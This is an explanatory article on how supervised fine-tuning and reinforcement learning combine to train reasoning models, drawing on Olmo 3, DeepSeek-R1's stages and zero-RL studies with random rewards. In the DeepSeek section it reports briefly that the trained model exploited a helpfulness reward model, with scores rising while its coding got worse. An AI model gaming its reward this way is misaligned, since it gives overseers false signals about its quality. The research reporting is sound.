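# How supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combine to build reasoning models, and why technical reports often leave this out

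## What are the two kinds of training, and why does one depend on the other?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. On a hard problem, it can run to thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

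Developers build most of these models with two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems itself, and training raises the probability of the attempts that earn more reward. SFT usually comes first, partly because of cost and partly because a model has to succeed often enough before RL can improve it.

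### The order of the stages

Both kinds of training come late in a model's development. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because it is fully open, which means the institute published the training data and code as well as the weights. Most other downloadable models are only open-weight, so the developer published the finished weights and little else. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives these amounts for the reasoning version.

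| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected math, code, question-answering and instruction data, some reasoning traces | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents | 50 or 100 billion tokens |
| SFT | Prompts with full traces and answers | About 2.25 million examples |
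| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 200,000 pairs |
| RL | Problems and a way to score answers | About 100,000 prompts |

Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token of ordinary text. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Mid-training uses the same kind of objective on a narrower set of data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes it as a bridge between broad pretraining text and the specialized tasks of RL. In Olmo 3, a short stage of training on long documents then completes the base model. Everything from SFT onward is post-training, including preference tuning, an optional stage that most recent reasoning models skip.

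The boundary between mid-training and SFT is blurry. The Olmo 3 team deliberately put reasoning traces into the mid-training data, so a base model that has had no SFT may already have been trained on many worked solutions. This makes it harder to tell what RL achieves "from scratch".

The SFT-then-RL order is older than reasoning models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat assistants (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by contractors, then applied RL with a reward from a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer.

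### Supervised fine-tuning: copying a solution

The data for SFT are pairs of a prompt and a demonstration. For a reasoning model the demonstration is a full trace followed by the final answer, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

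The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes.
- $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the demonstration. $D$ is the dataset that holds the pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over pairs drawn from it.
- $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the demonstration, $y_t$ is token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.
- $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to that token, given the prompt and the demonstration so far.

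The loss is the average negative log-probability of the demonstration's tokens. A token the model gave a probability of 90% adds about 0.11 to the sum, while one it gave 1% adds 4.6. The version above, from the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), averages over the tokens in each demonstration. Yu and colleagues use a plain sum instead, which gives long demonstrations more weight than short ones.

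A healthy supervised fine-tuning run is uneventful. Verma (2026) describes one in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about small-budget training. The loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps, on a few hundred worked solutions. This means the probability the model gave a typical demonstrated token rose from about 28% to about 74%.

In supervised fine-tuning, every token of every demonstration supplies a correction, so the signal is dense and training is stable. But the loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the model will copy a faulty solution as readily as a sound one. The model also trains only on the demonstrator's partial solutions, never on its own, so it gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these mistakes can compound as the model writes.

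Developers mostly get reasoning traces through distillation, and few pay people to write millions of them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, used traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Developers often add rejection sampling, which means generating many answers, keeping the correct ones and using them as supervised data. For part of its coding data, the Olmo 3 team had QwQ-32B write up to 16 answers to each prompt and kept those that passed a set of tests. A developer can also apply rejection sampling to answers from the model being trained, without a stronger teacher.

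### Reinforcement learning: grading the model's own attempts

RL does without the demonstrations. Its objective, which training tries to raise, is the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is again a prompt, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answering it with $y$. The important part is $y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$, which means the model being trained generates $y$ itself. Many versions also subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its starting point.

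RL researchers call the model a policy, so on-policy data is text written by the model being trained, such as Olmo 3's own attempts at a math problem. Off-policy data is text from another model or a person, such as a QwQ-32B trace in Olmo 3's SFT set. SFT normally uses off-policy data and RL mostly uses on-policy data, though mixed-policy methods combine the two within one run.

For reasoning models, the reward is usually verifiable, meaning that a program can check the model's answer. Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of Olmo 3, gives two examples in the lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and earns a reward of 1 if a program extracts the answer 77. The second asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the model earns 1 if the function gives 55 as the tenth number.

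A raw reward is hard to interpret, because a correct answer to an easy problem says little about how well the model reasoned. RL methods therefore compare each reward with a baseline. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the average of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

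$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of that attempt, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the six wrong ones, with a limit on the size of each update. Correct attempts get a larger advantage when they are rarer, so if only 1 of the 8 were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65.

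If all 8 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so software either adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero or discards the group, as the Olmo 3 team did. Either way, the problem contributes no reward signal. The same happens when all 8 attempts are correct, so GRPO learns only from problems that the model solves on some attempts and not others.

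*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and RL as the same operation, which raises or lowers the probability of some text by a certain weight. In SFT, the text comes from a dataset and the weight is always 1. In rejection sampling, the weight is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO, an RL method, the model generates the text and the weight is the advantage, which can be negative. So RL can train a model to stop doing something, which plain SFT cannot, but only if the model already does it.

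### Why the supervised stage usually comes first

That last condition is the root of the dependence. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and 0.1% of its attempts succeed, it gets at least one success on about 1.6% of problems. On the other 98.4%, every attempt fails and the computing time is wasted. A model that succeeds 5% of the time gets at least one success on about 56% of problems. So a short round of SFT that lifts the success rate from 0.1% to 5% makes roughly 35 times as many problems useful for RL, without any change to the RL method.

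The weaker model could instead make more attempts, but it would need about 820 per problem to reach the same 56%. That would take a lot of computing power, because generating attempts already accounts for most of the computation in RL. For Olmo 3, by Lambert's figures, this step took 5 to 14 times as much computing power as the training updates. SFT needs no such generation once the demonstrations exist. A supervised stage that prepares a model for RL in this way is called a cold start, and it is often small.

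The formula also underlies a common measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves 30 of 100 problems with one try each and 70 with 16, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 70%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that putting a measured success rate straight into the formula gives too low a figure on average. The better estimate takes $n$ attempts, of which $c$ are correct, and calculates how often a random choice of $k$ of them would include at least one correct attempt. With 2 correct attempts out of 8, this gives a pass@4 of 79%, while the simple formula gives 68%.

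The 56% assumes that the model has a 5% chance on every problem, but a model that always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest has the same average success rate. GRPO would get no training signal from that model, because every group of answers would be all right or all wrong. This is one reason researchers watch entropy, a measure of how varied the model's next-token choices are. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.06. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same solution 16 times, so its groups tend to be all right or all wrong. A good cold start therefore has to raise the success rate and still leave some variety in the solutions.

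Actual training runs fail as the arithmetic predicts. In Verma's first serious attempt at RL, the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model to solve even once. A later project to train a model to search for information stalled because the model's search queries were malformed and every attempt failed the same format check. After a short SFT stage on a few hundred well-formed traces, some attempts passed and others failed, and RL began to work with the same reward as before. In a case like this, SFT may add little reasoning ability, but it gets the output into a format that the checker can score.

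Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) ran a more controlled test in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a puzzle in which it had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found one, and its success rate stayed at zero under all four RL methods they tried, including three meant to cope with scarce rewards. On a smaller graph, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four methods worked.

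But the same experiment shows that a model can get past this problem without SFT, which Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately excluded. When they mixed in an equal share of medium-sized graphs, which the model could sometimes solve, ordinary RL taught it to solve the large ones too. The choice of easier problems mattered, because after practice on graphs with only two branches, the model often explored just two branches of the large graph and then stopped searching. Partial credit can also help. In the coding experiments of *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a reward for each test passed helped a model start improving on problems where no attempt had passed every test.

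RL depends on the model having a success rate above zero and below one. SFT is often used to reach that point, but pretraining and mid-training can be enough. When they are, a developer can try zero RL, which applies RL directly to a base model without SFT. Zhang and colleagues tested how problem difficulty affects RL, using small models they had trained from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on harder problems. RL on problems of 2 to 10 operations made single attempts more reliable but did not improve pass@128 in that range. They advise choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within k attempts. Many developers do something similar and, according to Lambert, keep problems that the model solves about 20% to 80% of the time.

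It is much less clear how much SFT is enough. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of models that search the web and use tools, found that about half of the papers it covered skipped the cold start for simplicity. The others reported steadier and faster RL. One of them, about a web agent called WebSailor, included an ablation, which is an experiment that removes or changes one component and holds the rest fixed. The version with a cold start ended up far better than the version with RL alone. However, WebSailor's tasks take many steps and early rewards are extremely sparse, and a cold start should help most in those conditions. The survey lists the best size and length of a cold start as an open question.

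## How did DeepSeek-R1 combine the two, and what did its first report leave out?

DeepSeek released a preprint describing R1's training alongside the model in January 2025. A peer-reviewed version, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in Nature that September. Most of the public detail about R1's supervised stages comes from the Nature paper's 83-page supplement.

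R1 is also a useful case because DeepSeek trained two models from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL alone, and DeepSeek-R1 with two rounds of SFT and two of RL.

### R1-Zero: RL with no supervised stage

V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. To make R1-Zero, the team applied GRPO directly to V3-Base, rewarding correct final answers and the use of a format that separated the reasoning from the answer.

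In each training step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy improved most on hard problems. On the most difficult of the five levels in MATH, a standard set of math problems, it rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels soon settled at 90% to 95%. The model also seemed to check its work more, as words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

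Practice wasn't the only cause, because after step 8,200 the team also doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and answer length jumped. The January preprint reported a final AIME score of 71.0%, so the longer limit may explain much of the difference between the two versions' scores.

The starting score of 15.6% also matters because it gave GRPO correct answers to reinforce from the first step. If the model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, 16 attempts would include at least one correct answer about 93% of the time. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for Nature, also stresses the quality of the base model in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

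Guo and colleagues suggest in the supplement that V3-Base started so well because its pretraining data contained a lot of math and code, which exposed it to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". So although R1-Zero's post-training used only RL, some of its reasoning ability came from pretraining.

The team also tested Qwen2-Math-7B, which was less likely to have seen such traces because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. After about 10,000 steps of RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This suggests that RL can work without long traces in the pretraining data. But the team also reports that early experiments with 7B and 16B models brought no meaningful gains on AIME. Qwen2-Math's heavy pretraining on math text might explain why it improved when the other 7B model did not.

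R1-Zero was good at math but a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between Chinese and English, and after reasoning it gave only the final answer. It was also weak at other tasks. On IFEval, a test of following format instructions, it scored 46.6%, against 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to general requests, it scored 24.7%, against V3's 70.0%.

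### The four stages of R1

For R1, the team went back to V3-Base and added supervised stages.

1. Cold start: the team fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of reasoning traces. They called the result Dev1.
2. First RL: Dev1 practiced on math, coding, science and logic problems, with a verifiable reward plus a reward for staying in one language. This produced Dev2.
3. Second SFT: the team used Dev2 to generate solutions, kept the correct ones and added data on other tasks. They fine-tuned V3-Base on the resulting 800,000 or so examples, which produced Dev3.
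4. Second RL: Dev3 trained on a mix of reasoning problems and general requests, which produced R1.

To make Dev3, the team discarded Dev2's weights and started again from the base model. Dev3 therefore had no RL of its own, and RL affected it only through the text that Dev2 generated.

The language reward in the first RL stage was the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. In an ablation on a 7B model, traces drifted into mixed languages without this reward but kept to one language with it. Math scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The team accepted that loss to make the traces readable.

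The second SFT set had about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. Simple rules couldn't check the answers to some of the reasoning problems, so the team used DeepSeek-V3 to compare those solutions with reference answers. The team also removed correct solutions that were hard to read. The other examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, and the team reused many of them from DeepSeek-V3's training.

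According to the supplement, math made up 49% of the examples, code 26% and general requests 22%. General examples were about 1,400 tokens long, compared with 6,100 for math, so they supplied only about 6% of the tokens. If the loss was summed over tokens, they would have contributed far less than 22% of it.

General requests have no answer to check, so in the second RL stage the team used two further models to score helpfulness and harmlessness. The model being trained can easily exploit such scores. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. The team therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

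### How DeepSeek made the cold-start data

The preprint listed several ways of collecting cold-start traces without saying how much each contributed. The supplement describes a process that began with R1-Zero.

1. The team gathered thousands of varied reasoning prompts, and R1-Zero generated several solutions to each.
2. Programs removed solutions with wrong answers, repetitive text or mixed languages.
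3. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style.
4. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote others, translating them into the language of the question where necessary. It also added a short, readable solution after each trace.
5. People checked the rewritten examples.

The team also collected 7,655 coding problems from the competition sites Codeforces and AtCoder. Because these sites don't publish their full tests, the team had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated test cases. They threw out tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected ones that could detect known wrong solutions. For trivial questions such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek-V3 wrote very short traces.

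People therefore contributed style and quality control, but most of the reasoning came from a model that had learned it through RL. Counting the R1-Zero run, the sequence behind R1 was RL, SFT, RL, SFT, RL. "SFT, then RL" fairly describes how the final model was trained, but it leaves out where the demonstrations came from.

DeepSeek also changed its stated reason for the cold start. In January the team wrote that it would prevent an unstable early phase of RL, make the output readable and improve performance. In the supplement, the team described the motive as "primarily product-driven". Users find a trace more engaging when it reads like first-person thoughts, so the team wrote the cold-start data in that style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I".

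Guo and colleagues warn that people may trust this style more than they should. They write that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and don't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. Kambhampati is skeptical of the traces because RL rewarded every token of a successful attempt, including any dead ends, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps before it helped produce it.

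### What each stage changed

Unlike the preprint, the Nature version gives scores for the three intermediate checkpoints. All figures in this table are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Test | R1-Zero (RL alone) | Dev1 (cold start) | Dev2 (first RL) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (second RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
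| LiveCodeBench (competition coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (competition coding) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval (format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Guo and colleagues compare Dev1 with R1-Zero and find that the cold start improved instruction following but weakened reasoning, which they attribute to the small dataset. That is true relative to R1-Zero, but Dev1 was made by applying SFT to V3-Base, which started at about 15.6% on AIME. From that starting point, a few thousand traces raised the score by more than 40 points and gave Dev1 much, though not all, of R1-Zero's skill at math.

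The first RL stage mostly improved reasoning. It raised the AIME score by 15 points and the Codeforces rating by 153, while the IFEval score barely changed. The second SFT stage improved practical coding most, raising the Aider score from 25.6% to 44.8%, probably because the new data included software engineering. The second RL stage had its largest effect on general requests, raising the AlpacaEval score by more than 25 points. It also added 283 points to the Codeforces rating, more than any earlier stage, but only 1.3 points to the LiveCodeBench score.

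On LiveCodeBench, the improvement came almost entirely from harder problems, because R1-Zero already solved 98% of the easy ones. On hard problems, the score rose from 17% for R1-Zero to 23% for Dev1, 30% for Dev2, 33% for Dev3 and 34% for R1.

In the table, Dev3, which had only SFT, scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, and R1-Zero, which had only RL, scored 77.9%. The test has 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points and the two scores are effectively equal. A reader could not tell from the scores alone which model had learned by imitation and which by trial and error. The tie doesn't mean that SFT could have replaced RL, though, because Dev3's demonstrations would not have existed without earlier RL.

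R1-Zero also still beat R1 on some benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and a Chinese high school math olympiad, where it scored 88.1% against R1's 78.8%. Guo and colleagues write in the supplement that SFT "may impede a model's ability to explore", because human solutions often leave out steps such as checking and reflection. They say their study demonstrates this. The scores fit the idea but don't test it fairly. R1-Zero's RL run used about 101,000 GPU hours, while all of R1's training used about 41,000, so Dev2 almost certainly had much less RL. Dev2 was also trained with the language reward, which R1-Zero was not. And the cold-start traces came largely from R1-Zero, so the comparison has little bearing on human-written solutions.

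A cleaner ablation would put V3-Base through R1's later stages with and without the cold start, using the same amount of RL in both runs. DeepSeek has not published one. The checkpoint scores follow only one training path, so we can't tell from them how much the cold start contributed to the final model.

### RL and distillation on the same 32B model

DeepSeek did publish a more direct comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy only with RL, for more than 10,000 steps on math, coding and science problems. It trained another only with SFT, on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. As a reference, it used QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

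| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL from the base model | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on the 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 90.6% | 54.5% | 41.9% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is the more economical way to build a small reasoning model, and that RL on small models takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation's results. That conclusion seems sound for a developer with access to a strong teacher model.

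The table is better evidence about where good traces come from than about whether models learn more from SFT or RL. The distilled model learned from text that a 671-billion-parameter model had written after its own RL, and the comparison does not count that earlier training. The data differed too, since the SFT set also covered general tasks. The team accepts part of this, and writes that going beyond current abilities may still require stronger base models and more RL.

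The experiment compares SFT alone with RL alone and omits a model trained with both, which would probably have beaten either at this size. The team wrote in the preprint that applying RL to the distilled models brought "significant further gains", but gave no scores and left the question to other researchers.

### What the Nature version added

Some of the new detail came from peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's own news story, the team responded to reviewers by toning down human-like descriptions of the model and clarifying technical points, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety.

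| Subject | January 2025 preprint | September 2025 version | Still unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start data | "Thousands" of examples and a list of methods | The procedure, filters and some prompts | The exact number and the full set |
| RL problems | General subject areas | Number of problems in each area | The full set and most of its sources |
| Second SFT set | About 600,000 reasoning and 200,000 other examples | Number and average length by subject, with three sample traces | The full set |
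| Effect of each stage | Scores for R1-Zero and R1 | Scores for Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 | The checkpoints' weights |
| Training cost | No figure | $294,000 | The split between R1's SFT and RL |
| Base model's data | No description | Web pages and e-books, including some AI-written text | A list of sources |

The preprint was fairly open by the standards of the field. It gave the order of the stages and the approximate size of the second SFT set, and it described two approaches that had failed. But it didn't give enough detail for a reader to rebuild the cold-start data or determine the effect of each stage.

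The supplement lists costs of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for the SFT data and $82,000 for R1's own training, assuming $2 per GPU hour. By these figures, the R1-Zero run, which supplied the cold-start traces, cost more than twice as much as training R1 itself. The supplement does not list costs for the annotators' work or for preliminary experiments on a smaller model. Training the base model had already cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American.

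Reviewers also asked whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. The team said it had not copied reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that V3-Base's web data contained AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that no copying had occurred, but thought other labs' replications meant that copying was not needed to explain R1's performance.

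Outsiders can't check such answers, because the full training data is still private. DeepSeek has released the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and six distilled models, along with code for running them and a sample of data. The supplement's list of released material doesn't include the training code or the full datasets.

A review in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* calls DeepSeek's disclosure of training data opaque and says this makes the work hard to reproduce. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a blog post about the review by the same author, complains that the paper's main text covers the data in a single sentence. According to the post, the supplement gives the number of math and coding problems but does not explain where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them, or whether they raise problems of bias or copyright. The review recommends that developers publish structured documentation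 for every dataset.

The criticism is a little too broad, because the supplement does name Codeforces, AtCoder and GitHub as sources and says that the math problems for SFT and RL came from competitions held before 2023. But that is very little information about the 395,000 math examples that make up half of the second SFT set.

Even the counts are sometimes unclear. A table in the supplement lists 17,000 RL problems for coding, including bug fixing, but the text gives 17,000 programming problems "along with 8k bug fixing problems", so the total could be 17,000 or 25,000.

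The account of the base model's data is also hard to interpret. The supplement says that V3-Base trained "exclusively" on plain web pages and e-books. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a center that studies large AI models, compares this with DeepSeek's statement that it obtains proprietary datasets from third parties under signed agreements. Both statements can be true if the licensed data consists of e-books, or if DeepSeek used it for other models or later stages of training. DeepSeek has not published a list of datasets that would show which is the case.

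## Can reinforcement learning produce reasoning without a supervised stage?

R1-Zero learned competition math with no post-training except RL, but DeepSeek has not published the training data for its base model, V3-Base, so outsiders can't tell how much worked reasoning the data contained. Researchers have since applied RL directly to many smaller base models, and it usually improves them. They still disagree about how much of the reasoning comes from RL and how much the base models had already learned.

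### Zero RL on ten open models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the same simple recipe to ten base models, six from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and four from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. They trained each model with GRPO on about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format.

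All ten models improved. The table gives percentage scores before and after RL for seven of them.

| Base model | Average of six math tests | GSM8K | AIME 2024 (average of 32 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | 21.2 → 75.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 39.7 → 79.2 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 28.4 → 78.5 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 78.6 → 92.0 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
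| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | 36.7 → 49.5 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 88.2 → 91.7 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 92.9 → 95.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

The models differed greatly in what they learned, which the averages don't show. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of the average gain came from GSM8K, and their AIME scores stayed near zero. Only Mistral-Small-24B and the Qwen models with at least 7 billion parameters scored above 10% on AIME.

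Zeng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label habits such as checking a result or backtracking from a dead end. In Mistral-Small-24B, these two habits appeared in almost no answers before RL and in about half of them afterward. This is some of the best evidence for zero RL, because the habits were so rare before. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B already had them, and RL changed their frequency very little. Mistral-7B wrote longer answers after RL, but many were incoherent text in several languages, so length alone is a poor sign of reasoning.

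Success also depended on the choice of problems and the reward rules. When Mistral-7B trained only on the harder MATH problems, it rarely earned a reward and training collapsed, while Qwen2.5-7B did best when trained on those same problems. Llama-3.1-8B failed to learn when answers outside a required box were penalized, because the penalty also applied to correct answers in the wrong format.

To test whether a short supervised stage would fix such problems, the team fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality math solutions and started RL from the checkpoints at 100 and 500 steps. Both versions began RL well ahead of the base model, but the base model reached a higher final accuracy. The version with 500 steps ended up worse than the one with 100, and both fine-tuned versions did less checking than the base model.

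This result counts against SFT on short solutions that did not come from a reasoning model and so contained few examples of checking work or changing approach. Zeng and colleagues suggest that long reasoning traces, like those in R1's cold start, might avoid the problem, but they did not test this.

### Reasoning habits in the base model

Some base models may have already learned to reason, which could explain the differences between model families. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

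Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical RL, Qwen solved about 60% of puzzles and Llama about 30%. Even before RL, Qwen checked its results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backward from the target more often than Llama.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, the team fine-tuned Llama on traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. After the same RL, Llama matched Qwen. Traces with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Traces of the same length filled with placeholder text did not help, and Llama stayed at 30% to 35%. So the benefit came from the habits themselves rather than from correct answers or longer output.

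The team then taught the habits through pretraining instead. They searched math web pages for examples, found few, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite the pages as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens of this text and then matched Qwen after RL. A control version trained on the same amount of rewritten math with few of the habits improved only a little.

Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, about 12,000 times as many as these 8.3 million. Habits scattered through a mix that large would probably have less effect than the smaller set on its own. Even so, a very small share of the data could determine whether zero RL works, and a developer might not know it was there.

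Mistral-Small-24B is a partial counterexample, since it showed almost no checking or backtracking before RL and acquired both through it. RL can strengthen even a rare habit if it sometimes leads to a correct answer, and this larger model may have succeeded often enough for that to happen. Gandhi and colleagues' evidence comes from two small models and a puzzle that rewards trying and abandoning ideas, and they expect other tasks to depend on other habits.

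### Why random rewards can raise scores

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to earn one as a correct answer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models and made some of them worse. Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer benchmark.

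This makes improvement after RL much weaker evidence that a Qwen model learned from the reward. Many early zero-RL experiments used Qwen models and older math tests, where the problem is worst.

Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favors whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes a code-like style of reasoning that works well on math.
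- Qwen may have memorized the test. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B sees the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it can reconstruct 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that RL with uninformative rewards pushes the model to retrieve stored answers.
- The starting score may be too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen base models do much worse with the official chat format. Some of the gain could come from adjusting to the prompt.
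- Strong models make fewer mistakes for random rewards to reinforce. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) favors this explanation and denies that its own training problems overlap with Qwen's data, because they don't appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. That argument depends on the list being complete.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more revealing test using OLMo 2, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The researchers generated new grade-school arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorized the answers, and trained each checkpoint with RL for 500 steps using either correct or random rewards.

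Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by more than about half a point on average. By the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised it from 2.5% to an average of 82%, while random rewards added only 4.3 points. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, on a selected mix of high-quality and task-focused data, random rewards raised the score from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

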